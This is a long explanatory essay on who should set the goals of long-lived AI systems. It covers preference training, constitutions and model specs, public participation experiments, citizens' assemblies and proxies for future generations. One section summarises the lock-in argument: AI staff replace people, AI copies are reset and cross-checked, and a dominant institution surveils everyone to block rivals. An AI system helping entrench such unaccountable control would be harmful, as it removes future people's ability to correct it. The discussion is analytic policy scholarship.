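# Who sets the goals of long-lived AI systems: public participation and proxies for future generations

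## What it means to set the goals of an AI system that outlasts its makers

People who build an AI system decide what it should try to do and what it should refuse to do. For most software, that decision doesn't last long, because a new version soon replaces the old one. But an AI system might go on acting for decades, and so might a line of systems in which developers train each model to keep the values of the one before. The term "long-lived AI system" covers both cases, because in each the system is still acting after the people who chose its goals have left office or died.

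Who should choose the goals of such a system? The people living under it today have an obvious interest in them, and so do people born later. Those born later cannot vote, complain or answer a survey now, so they could take part only through proxies, meaning living people, offices or AI models that represent them. All of these parties would be trying to influence the system's specification, which states the goals and limits that developers train it to follow. A specification can be a document that anyone can read or a set of numbers that nobody can interpret.

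### How goals get into a model

A large language model first learns to predict text, and at that stage nobody has chosen its goals. Developers add goals afterwards, in two main ways.

The older route learns a reward from people's comparisons. A worker sees two answers to the same request and marks the better one. After many thousands of such choices, a separate program called a reward model learns to give every answer a score, r, so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer a person would pick. In the usual form, the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

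P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while an answer that leads by two points has about an 88% chance of being preferred. Further training then pushes the language model towards answers that score highly. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 with about 40 contractors, most of them in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another on roughly 73% of comparisons. The resulting goal is a kind of average of their differing judgments, stored in the reward model and never written down by anyone.

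The newer route starts from an AI constitution, a written specification of values and rules. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model answer harmful requests, criticise its answers using written principles, and rewrite them. They then trained the model on the rewrites. Next they showed a model pairs of answers, asked which one fitted a principle better, and used its choices to train a reward model, just as the contractors' choices had been used. Both routes can therefore end in a learned reward, but the comparisons come from people's opinions in one and from a model's reading of a text in the other.

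Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, accepts that a model can read a constitution as instructions before each conversation, but thinks the more important use is creating and grading training data. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, likewise reports that Anthropic uses its constitution to produce synthetic training examples and to rank responses. Whoever edits the text therefore gains some control over the model's goals, though both of the companies discussed next admit that this control is imperfect.

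### Who writes the documents now

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. An earlier version, from 2023, was much shorter. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay on the *California Law Review* website, traces that version's principles to sources such as the UN Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The new one, *Claude's Constitution*, is a 79-page essay with named authors. Amanda Askell, a philosopher, wrote most of it. Joe Carlsmith, whose talk is quoted above, wrote significant parts of many sections, and three other senior figures contributed, according to the acknowledgements. Nearly 40 other employees commented or helped with drafting. Seventeen outsiders commented in detail, including a bishop, a priest, legal scholars and several AI safety researchers.

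The listed contributors also include several Claude models, which gave feedback and in many cases wrote first-draft text. Earlier models therefore already slightly influence the values of later ones.

Askell and colleagues expect to revise the text, and they think parts of it may come to look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong in retrospect". Anthropic decides who revises it. Askell still led the team that shapes Claude's character in October 2026, when Valentine (2026) interviewed her for *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*. If the parties whose instructions Claude should heed disagree about safety, Askell and colleagues give the final say to Anthropic's official decision-making processes. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks the company to promise that it will always consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about changes, and will say publicly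 if it overrides either. That seems reasonable, though people outside the company would still have no vote.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, first released in 2024. Its authorship is spread more widely. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a process in which any employee can propose a change, dozens of people have written text, and a broad group from different parts of the company approves the result. Most updates start from public feedback, problems found in testing, changes in the company's safety policies, or new products. OpenAI revises the Spec often. It did so on August 18, 2026, as its *Model Release Notes* record, and again on October 29, when *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*,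 compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

OpenAI's drafters usually aim for a text that runs zero to three months ahead of what the models already do. That horizon is sensible for a product but too short for a system that might still be acting in fifty years.

### Why duration matters

While an AI system's goals are easy to revise, a mistake about whom to consult does limited damage, because the next revision can fix it. With long-lived systems, the worry is that at some point there may be no next revision. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) make the most detailed case for taking this worry seriously in *AGI and Lock-in*. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and argue that it would make it technologically feasible to build institutions that stay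 stable for millions of years.

They begin by arguing that written laws and scriptures preserve values poorly, since nobody can ask a dead author about a case the author never imagined. An AI system could do better by questioning an institution's founders at length about edge cases. The institution could then keep that system on file and restart it whenever a hard question came up. Anthropic already does a mild version of this. Askell and colleagues record its commitment to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the models it has deployed for as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases.

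An institution can preserve digital data almost without error by keeping several copies and using the value that most copies give for each bit. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of flipping in some period. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong falls to about 0.03%, and with five to about 0.001%. Redundancy can also protect computation with modest extra work, since the total work for a calculation of w steps grows in proportion to w log w. All this assumes that the copies fail independently. A meteor strike on a data centre could destroy several at once, so the institution would spread its copies around the world.

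Even a perfect record of a goal has no effect unless someone acts on it, and human staff have goals of their own. In this argument, AI systems that share the institution's goal therefore replace them. These systems would have to keep learning about the world, which might change their values. Finnveden and colleagues list ways to counter this. The institution could often reset its systems to a state it had already tested. It could have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, or give many fresh copies the information on a hard case, each in a different order, and compare their verdicts. It could also avoid any line of argument that kept changing the systems' minds or, in the extreme case, stop philosophical inquiry altogether.

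The last step is defence. Regimes have fallen to invasion, succession struggles, new technology and revolt. Nazi Germany, which Hitler said would last a thousand years, lasted twelve. An institution with uncontested military and economic power, staffed by machines that obey it and do not age, would be much less vulnerable to these threats. It could watch everyone else closely enough to stop a rival from forming.

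The three authors claim only that such an institution is feasible. They consider the arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption solid, but are less sure that AI systems would take on the intended values and keep them. They are most confident that an institution could last millions of years on Earth, since it could do so by letting everything stagnate. For trillions of years, they think the probability that it is feasible is at least 20%.

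Current practice most clearly fails to support the premise about alignment, which means getting a system to have the goals its makers intend. OpenAI concedes that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Finnveden and colleagues reply that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem. The systems need be no smarter than people, their values need only be close enough, and their makers could use slow and wasteful safety methods because a dominant institution need not fear being outcompeted. This reply has some force, but it relies on the premise about dominance, since an institution that still has rivals risks being outcompeted if it is slow.

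Dominance is also contestable, since it would take something like agreement among most of the world's economic and military powers, and the three authors regard coordination as a much bigger obstacle than cost. They accept that almost nobody might want an institution whose goals they could not later change. They also grant that if moral reflection leads every sufficiently curious institution to similar conclusions, the early choice of values matters less, except for institutions that refuse to reflect.

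According to Finnveden and colleagues, global value lock-in happens when powerful actors come to hold a much smaller range of values than seemed possible before, and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. They point out that this definition would include a thoughtful society that has settled its views but remains open to persuasion. The term "value lock-in" usually brings to mind a more worrying state, in which a single set of values controls the future and nobody can change it in practice.

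The question of who should set the goals, though, depends very little on whether a system could last trillions of years. A system that acts for forty years already outlasts most careers and many governments. The three authors also describe how lock-in could happen gradually, with an institution that might first secure a few decades of stability, then a few centuries, without any single moment of decision. They think stability could be good if it leaves room for some change, for instance through democratic votes or moral reflection, which is the idea behind proposals for keeping goals revisable.

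### Whose views, measured how, combined by what rule

Suppose a developer decides to let society choose an AI system's goals. Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, argued in *Social choice ethics in artificial intelligence* (2020) that this settles much less than it seems to, because society has no single view. A designer still has to decide three things: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them into one (aggregation).

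An invented case shows how much the outcome depends on the answers. An AI system will manage a town's groundwater for the next century, and 100 residents must choose between fast, steady and slow pumping. Forty-five of them rank fast first, then steady, then slow. Thirty-five rank slow first, then steady, then fast. The other 20 rank steady first, then slow, then fast. If the option with the most first choices wins, the system pumps fast.

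- Change standing, by adding 40 proxy votes for future residents who would rank slow first, and slow wins with 75 of 140.
- Change measurement, by polling the same 100 people after a weekend with a hydrologist. If 20 of the fast pumpers now put steady first, steady wins with 40.
- Change aggregation, by keeping the original answers but comparing the options two at a time. Steady beats fast by 55 to 45 and slow by 65 to 35, so steady wins again.

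No resident of the town lied or made an arithmetic mistake, and none of the three changes is obviously unfair. Baum also argued that designers cannot avoid the questions by leaving the system to answer them, since any procedure it used would already contain answers. Rejecting public choice does not avoid them either, because a philosopher writing the goals alone still has to decide whether future generations count.

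The documents now in use also answer these three questions, even if unintentionally. Those with a direct say in Claude's constitution were employees, invited commenters and, in a limited way, the models. Anthropic learned their views from comments on drafts, and a few lead authors used editorial judgment to combine them. Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on principles drawn from a public vote, answered all three questions differently.

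### Speaking for other people, and how much say they get

Having standing does not tell a representative how to behave. Political theorists distinguish a delegate, who follows the stated wishes of the people represented, from a trustee, who acts on a judgment of their interests. Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of the trustee in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a member of parliament who sacrificed his judgment to their opinion would betray them. By 1780 he had lost their support, and he withdrew from the contest for the seat. Unborn people can't deny a trustee their support as Bristol's voters did. They have also stated no wishes, so nobody can serve as their delegate in the ordinary sense. A proxy for them either acts as a trustee or works from a prediction of what they will want, which has its own problems.

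The distinction between delegates and trustees also applies to how developers want their models to behave. In March 2026 OpenAI wanted its models to act more like delegates, following instructions in an order of authority and not pursuing the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. Askell and colleagues want a model closer to a trustee, with good judgment as the general aim, but for now they give human oversight priority over the model's judgment.

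How much power the public has in any of this is a separate matter, and the word "participation" tends to blur it. Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen involvement in urban renewal, made that complaint in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Her ladder has eight rungs:

| Rung, from the bottom | What happens | Arnstein's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manipulation, therapy | Officials use meetings to win residents over or to adjust their attitudes | Non-participation |
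| Informing, consultation, placation | Residents hear the plans, give opinions, or get a few seats on a committee that others control | Tokenism |
| Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | Residents share decisions, hold a majority, or run the programme | Citizen power |

The test of participation is whether the people consulted can change the outcome when officials disagree with them. By that test, a published specification with a feedback form ranks as informing or consultation on Arnstein's ladder. Inviting seventeen people to comment is still consultation, however distinguished they are. This does not prove the resulting documents are bad, and Arnstein herself treated the ladder as a simplification. But a company can truthfully report that it listened to thousands of people while keeping every decision for itself. A proxy for future people could reach the top of the ladder, with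 a veto over the specification, but the proxy would hold that power, not the people it represents.

There are five positions on how to set the goals of such a system. Some people want the living public to write the specification. Others would appoint human representatives for future people now, and still others would train AI models to represent those who are absent. A more ambitious proposal is to have the system infer what people would come to want, while a more cautious one is to let each generation revise the goals. Supporters of these positions disagree about whether public participation confers an authority that existing institutions lack, whether anyone can represent people who do not yet exist, and whether any rule can combine preferences across people and across time.

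## The view that living publics should write the specification

Supporters of public participation argue that the people living under a long-lived AI system should set its goals. They first point out how few people decide now. Anthropic conceded in its policy memo *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) that "a small number of AI developers" mostly set AI systems' values and that the public has little chance to weigh in. In October 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits. Austin (2026) replied in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, "Nobody elected Altman to make that choice." The political theorist Hélène Landemore helps to design citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot to learn, deliberate and recommend. She argues in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that "more people,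 not fewer, need a say before consequential decisions are made."

Nobody elects the engineers who design bridges, so being few and unelected doesn't by itself disqualify the people who write a specification. But a specification also settles questions of value, and OpenAI itself argues that intelligence alone cannot tell anyone which ethical trade-offs to make. If expertise can't settle those questions, experts have a weaker claim to settle them for everyone else. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) adds that people whom a system harms are well placed to recognise the harm, and that judgments about what is toxic or biased vary from one reader to the next. Another reason comes from the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who thinks the task is to find principles that people widely regard as fair, rather than the true moral theory. On that account, somebody who loses the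 argument over a principle can still accept the outcome, provided the procedure gave nobody an arbitrary advantage.

Any real procedure will leave people out, and Landemore admits that hers would too. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions for men, and that later generations kept those constitutions but corrected the exclusion. This is a good reply for ordinary constitutions, but it depends on excluded people later getting a chance to change the text, which value lock-in would prevent.

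### Collective Constitutional AI, stage by stage

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the American public to write principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. Huang and colleagues believe it was the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public. The model is long obsolete, but they documented the choices involved in turning participants' opinions into training, and anyone repeating the exercise would face most of them.

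A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region, though its tracking tools did not allow matching by race. The researchers kept only people who had read about generative AI or discussed it with family and friends, because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data. The filter probably made the votes better informed, but it excluded people who will also live under these systems.

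Participants then used Polis, an open-source platform on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 examples to start, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Each participant had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. In all, they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything off topic, which left 275 statements. The removed statements included "The AI should report illegal activity", because the model had no means of reporting anything and adding a line to its constitution would not have changed that. The decision is easy to defend, but a participant had asked for something from an AI system that the training method had no way to express.

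The next step was to decide which statements had enough support. Polis sorts voters into opinion groups by their voting patterns, and here it found two, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers estimated the share of each group that would agree with a statement and multiplied the shares:

group-aware consensus = (share of group A agreeing) × (share of group B agreeing)

Suppose 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement. About three-quarters of all participants support it, yet it scores only 0.38. A statement with 86% support in each group scores 0.74. The cut-off turned out to be 0.723, so only the second statement would get in.

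*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as a kind of majority rule, which is a little harsh because multiplying the shares gives a united dissenting group something close to a veto. But the formula protects only groups that the clustering detects. People who share a religion or a disability but are scattered across both clusters could lose every vote without lowering any score by much.

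The researchers based the cut-off on Anthropic's own constitution, which they called the Standard constitution. They counted 95 distinct ideas in it, then took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas there too. They wanted the two documents to be comparable, and they worried that a text of very different length might disrupt training. Their reasons were sensible, but they let the length of the developer's document determine how much of the public's list was kept.

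Finally, they turned the opinions into training instructions. Two people split the statements into separate ideas, and three people merged those that overlapped, settling disagreements by consensus. They then reworded the results to fit the training method, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Participants had voted on the statements one at a time and were not asked to approve the finished document.

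Seven people wrote the paper, five from Anthropic and two from the Collective Intelligence Project. Between stages, they decided whom to screen out, which examples to show, what to moderate, where to cut and how to reword. They acknowledge that several of these decisions were subjective, and they published the voting data so that others could try different ones. They also decided not to weight the principles by importance, and left the model to resolve conflicts between them. These conflicts may matter more than the principles for a system that acts over decades, because almost everyone can agree that an AI should be both honest and kind.

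### What changed in the model's behaviour

The public's constitution shared roughly half its concepts with Anthropic's. It put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, including for people with disabilities. More than half of its principles described behaviour to encourage, while Anthropic's focused on behaviour to avoid.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each document and kept everything else the same, including the random seeds. On standard tests, letting the public write the principles caused no measurable loss of ability. The model with the public's constitution answered 72.3% of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 85.6% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The other model scored 72.4% and 85.2%.

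The two models differed most clearly in social bias. The researchers measured this with BBQ, a set of questions that can't be answered from the information given, to see whether the model falls back on a stereotype. The public's model showed less bias than the other on all nine social dimensions. The reduction was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility.

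Human raters made 500 comparisons for each pair of models and found little difference between them. The gap in helpfulness was well within the margin of error. The gap in harmlessness was 22 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, which means that one model would win about 53 comparisons in 100. Huang and colleagues label that score "harmlessness" in their text and "harmfulness" in their table, so it is hard to be sure which model did better.

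On a test of political opinions, the public's model reflected Americans' views slightly less well than its twin did, by two or three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this happened because the public's model more often declined to give political opinions. If so, it sounded less like the people who wrote its rules because they had asked for an impartial assistant. What people want from an AI system is different from what they think about politics, so a developer who trained a model to imitate this public's opinions would have missed what people had asked for.

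The two models also responded differently in some conversations. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

Only the constitution differed, so the change of text very probably caused the change in behaviour. But the comparison can't show that public authorship was responsible. A few Anthropic employees could have written a document that stressed impartiality and disability, and it might have reduced bias just as much. To separate the effect of authorship from the effect of content, somebody would need to train further models on several documents by experts and several by members of the public. Landemore takes the result as evidence that public input can make a model better, and it is some evidence that a public can notice what a small team has missed.

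The researchers also did not directly measure whether the model obeyed its principles, and they acknowledged that they had no method for doing so. In February 2025, more than half a year later, *C3AI* (2025) still described how closely such models follow a specific principle as uninvestigated. A public that writes a specification needs some way to check that the model follows it, especially if the people who wrote it won't be there to object.

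### OpenAI's grants and surveys

In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams, picked from nearly 1,000 applicants, to design and test democratic ways of deciding the rules for AI. It described the programme when announcing a public event, *Collective Alignment*. One team gave participants voting tokens to spread over many statements, so that they could show how strongly they felt. Another had experts work through specific scenarios, somewhat as judges build up case law. *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that many of the teams found that people's views changed often, even from one day to the next. OpenAI concluded that a process should be thorough enough to reach values that are hard to change and sensitive enough to detect changes in people's views.

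After the grants, OpenAI formed a team called Collective Alignment to design a complete process for turning outside input into model behaviour. The company ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, and in August 2025 it published the fullest test so far in *Collective alignment*.

For that study OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries and originally from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. They were shown between five and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, rather than the Model Spec itself. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt, explained the ranking, scored some grading criteria and wrote their own.

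To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the document. Participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure falls short of an endorsement of the Spec. It probably counts pairs of answers, in which case guessing would give 50%. OpenAI also points out that training on human preferences had probably influenced how GPT-5, the ranking model, read the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from GPT-5 predicting what people like, whatever the Spec says.

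OpenAI then looked for changes to the text that would narrow the gaps. In one method, a reasoning model examined the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether it raised agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked them against what participants had written. The researcher noticed that people would want a model to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. The researcher's method was better, but it is harder to expand because no researcher can read the responses of millions of people.

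The proposals went to internal review, where staff weighed them against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that no single conversation would reveal. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a software vendor's summary, lists what happened to the main ones:

| What participants favoured | What OpenAI did | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political content for a broad or unspecified audience | Adopted, as a clarification of the Spec | The existing text was ambiguous |
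| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused | Risk of political targeting of individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Needs more research and product work |

The refusal may well have been right, because participants judged one conversation at a time and had no reason to consider a million personalised political messages. But the pattern is a problem for anyone hoping that the public would write the document. OpenAI accepted changes that clarified its existing position and rejected or postponed those that would have altered it. It acknowledges that public proposals are less likely to succeed when they would change rules with higher authority. It also never asked participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant.

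OpenAI does not seem to have run another round of this kind in 2026. Its March 2026 account of the Spec still lists collective alignment among its ways of gathering feedback but does not report a new study. OpenAI has also released CoVal, a dataset with grading criteria written by survey participants, which it offers as a tool for understanding disagreement and not as a statement of what everyone wants. Anthropic has gathered views on a much larger scale. Landemore recounts that in a single week it used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they use AI and what they hope for from it. Anthropic learned a lot about its customers this way but did not ask them to vote on Claude's constitution.

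### Deliberating instead of answering a survey

All of these exercises collected opinions that people already had or could form in a few minutes. Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polling offers only broad indicators of how the public may judge a proposal. Supporters of deliberation want people to hear evidence and one another's reasons before their views are counted. Polis falls between polling and deliberation, because participants see and vote on each other's statements but never discuss them. Huang and colleagues suggest that discussion might have produced more reflective public views.

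The most ambitious version of the idea comes from Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, who want powerful institutions and AI systems to follow "the will of humanity". They take their starting point from Thomas Hobbes, who described a person's will as the last desire or aversion before acting, once deliberation is over. They stretch this to cover a person's settled judgments about every possible future. If the symbol w with a superscript i stands for the will of person i at time t, the will of humanity is the whole collection:

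wₜ = {wₜ¹, wₜ², …, wₜᴺ}

Nobody could write this collection down. The definition keeps every person's judgments separate and contains no rule for turning them into one decision. Konya and colleagues say an AI system would need such a rule, but they decline to choose one. They also think a system that affects only some people should follow only those people's will.

They argue that humanity should choose its own future, and that whatever goal people give to an all-powerful system will largely become that future. Humanity must therefore choose the goal, and any goal that departs from its will risks taking the choice away. This definition is hard to apply to a long-lived system because the subscript t limits the collection to the N people alive at time t. A will measured in 2026 leaves out everyone born later, and a system still following it in 2076 would be following the will of a group that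 included people who had since died. On this definition, alignment would mean measuring humanity's will repeatedly.

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, shows what a small piece of such a process might look like. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many statements that the group might accept. A reward model uses each member's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings by comparing drafts two at a time, much as in the groundwater example, and the winner goes back to the group. Members criticise it, the system drafts revisions in response, and the members choose between them.

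The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were fellow participants picked at random, so the result doesn't show that the machine would do better than a professional mediator. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average after the process, and a further trial with a representative sample of the British population gave similar results. The machine did not check facts, and participants gave their criticisms to it instead of talking to each other. The experiments tested it on ordinary political questions. Its main contribution to setting AI goals is probably a way of drafting text that thousands of small groups could criticise, which neither Polis nor OpenAI's rankings provided.

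### A citizens' assembly for the whole world

Michiel Bakker, who helped to build the Habermas Machine, has suggested using AI models to produce a global constitution for AI. Landemore turned the suggestion into a plan with three tiers:

- Within months, AI models would consult as many people as possible through products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, and draft a short statement of what people want AI to do and never do. The results could show differences between regions instead of a single average.
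- People would then discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators.
- Over several years, countries would hold citizens' assemblies and, where possible, referendums. A global assembly would finally ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

She thinks face-to-face deliberation is better, and she puts the quick consultation first only because there may not be time for anything else. The consultation would draw on the users of a few products, who don't represent humanity, and the models summarising their views have their own biases. She cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models often expressed more extreme values than the average person and a narrower range of moral views than people hold worldwide. The later tiers are meant to correct these problems, but a draft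 written by AI models may be hard to replace once governments start quoting it.

Meta has tried something like the second tier. In 2022 it brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into small online discussions about harassment in virtual reality. In 2023 and 2024 it held two forums on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 people. Landemore would like Meta to turn these forums into a permanent institution.

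In a further proposal, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, ask how developers could slow down when each fears that its rivals won't. They compare the situation to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, but a hunter who stops trusting the others will go after a hare. The stag represents a pace slow enough for safety, and the hare represents a temporary lead.

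An invented example shows why trust matters so much. Suppose a joint slowdown is worth 10 to each developer, racing is worth 6 whatever the others do, and slowing down while anyone else races is worth 0. Slowing down then has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that everyone else slows down is above 60%. If a developer has four rivals, each independently 70% likely to keep its word, the chance that all four slow down is only 24%, so the developer should race. If inspections raise the 70% to 90%, that chance rises to 66% and the developer should slow down, even though the payoffs are the same.

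Landemore and Tang conclude that the developers need assurance rather than coercion, which requires inspections and a witness all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators inside, but evaluators the companies engage, using risk thresholds the companies define, won't reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

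Their proposal is about speed, and the stag hunt does not apply as well to goals. A developer that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, but one that lets the public write its specification may lose little, since the public's model in the 2023 experiment was as capable as the model it was compared with. Some public choices would cost developers money, such as asking for a model that is less engaging or refuses more work. Even so, developers have a weaker excuse for waiting for one another on goals than on speed.

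The independence of the assembly does carry over, because rivals and users have good reason to doubt the result if the company that trains a model also chooses the participants, the questions and the cut-offs. The need for inspection carries over too. Evaluators with access to training could check whether a company had used the public's text and whether the model followed it, a check that Collective Constitutional AI lacked.

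Citizens' assemblies may even be better suited to setting the goals of AI systems than to setting the pace of AI development. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are exceptionally good at saying what a society values and how much risk it will bear for it, partly because nobody needs them to diagnose an urgent technical incident, so they can take their time. The pace of AI development, by contrast, depends on technical facts that may change while members are still being briefed.

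In other designs, participants do less. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 people, representative of the United States, who would train for three months, serve for two years and select three AI constitutions from a pool of candidates. Because members would not draft anything, they would be spared weeks of work on wording, but whoever chose the candidate constitutions would have most of the power.

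The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly, wants community assemblies and global deliberation to become part of how governments deal with AI. Its interim secretariat, the research group Connected by Data, had been comparing designs for such processes since at least 2024. Its *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) included a network of local dialogues feeding one global report, and an expert body that would pay existing assemblies to take up AI questions. In July 2026 the campaign launched a white paper and sent recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and in September it was running workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. So far it has worked on who gets heard in international talks rather than on what goes into a model's training.

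### Whether public input binds anyone

No developer appears to have made public input binding. In DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*, Claudia Chwalisz, who founded an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, describes the companies' experiments as promising but constrained. The companies control the agenda, often exclude the key questions, and can ignore the answers. This counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder of participation, however many people take part. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* similarly says that companies and policymakers treated many early efforts as "nice to have" and kept them separate from the main decisions.

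Public input has had some effect. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle to their constitution encouraging respect for disability rights, and it credited Collective Constitutional AI. OpenAI changed its wording on political content. The companies chose to make these changes, which were small but affected documents that shape widely used products. Anthropic did not repeat the public process when it wrote its much longer constitution of January 2026, which is why Landemore says the company has its proof of concept and lacks only the will to use it.

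A company could bind itself by promising in advance to train on whatever text an assembly approved, within limits set by law and safety. It could also let an assembly veto changes to a few important passages. A weaker option, though still more than participants get now, would be to publish a reasoned reply to each recommendation it rejected. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers a scale of "Democracy Levels" with milestones that would let outsiders judge how far such a promise went.

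Even Landemore's global constitution would not be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments face consequences for violating. She and the philosopher John Tasioulas had earlier gone further, proposing that a citizens' assembly with members from all over the world replace OpenAI's appointed board or sit alongside it, as Democracy Without Borders records. The assembly would then have authority over the company as well as its specification, and could object if the company stopped following the specification.

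## The view that future people need human representatives now

The surveys, votes and assemblies described so far, even Landemore's global assembly, include only people who are alive today. But most of the people who live under a long-lived AI system may be born after its makers have settled its goals. Some political theorists want living people to speak for those later generations, from an office or a seat with defined powers, while the decisions that will affect them are still open.

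The case for these representatives starts from a weakness in elections. Thompson (2010), in *Representing future generations*, calls it presentism, a bias in laws towards present generations over future ones, and traces it to four causes. People tend to prefer immediate benefits to distant ones, and a government that responds to them will do the same. Democracies also rest on the idea that the people affected by a law judge it best, which favours those it affects now. Politicians hold office for a few years and want results before they leave. Older voters are also numerous, so they win pensions and health care that younger people pay for, including some who can't vote yet.

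AI companies don't answer to voters, but they work under similar short-term pressures. OpenAI's drafters write for models at most about three months away, and the people who rank the models' answers judge conversations that someone might have today.

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, John and MacAskill expect future generations to outnumber the living by thousands or millions to one, and hold that future people have the same moral value as anyone alive. If votes followed that ratio, the living would have almost no say. The proposals below all stop far short of that. Thompson would not want to go that far either, because he thinks one of democracy's virtues is that it rarely sacrifices a living generation for a distant goal.

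Thompson answers four reasons for thinking that future people need no special attention:

- Parents care about their children, so generations look after one another. He replies that this link weakens with distance, while many policies have their largest effects a century or more ahead.
- Future people will probably be richer and know more. But some damage is irreversible, and he doubts they would accept better technology as fair payment for a ruined atmosphere.
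- Poor people alive today have a stronger claim. He partly agrees, and accepts that rich countries may need to help poor ones before worrying about the debts of their own next few generations. He denies that this justifies heavily discounting the claims of people further off.
- Nobody knows what future people will want. Thompson takes this objection most seriously, and he builds his own proposal on it.

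### A trustee for the power to decide

Thompson argues that if nobody can know what later people will want, the living should protect later people's ability to decide for themselves. He calls this democratic trusteeship. His trustees protect only future people's interest in having a working democratic process, whereas an ordinary trustee acts on a judgment of someone's interests as a whole.

Thompson adapts a principle from John Locke, who thought people could take land for themselves if they left "enough and as good" for others. In the modest version, each generation must leave its successors at least as much capacity for collective decisions as it has. In the demanding version, it must give them as much control as it can without reducing its own. Thompson doesn't choose between the two, and neither requires predicting what future people will want.

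Thompson's principle, though not written about AI, is easy to apply to a specification. Suppose a developer plans to train a line of models on a text meant to last thirty years. A trustee of this kind would ask who can amend the text, whether a later majority could have the models retrained, and whether the models would help or obstruct that retraining. The trustee would take no position on how the models should talk about politics or sex. This narrow role makes it harder for trustees to present their own politics as the wishes of future people.

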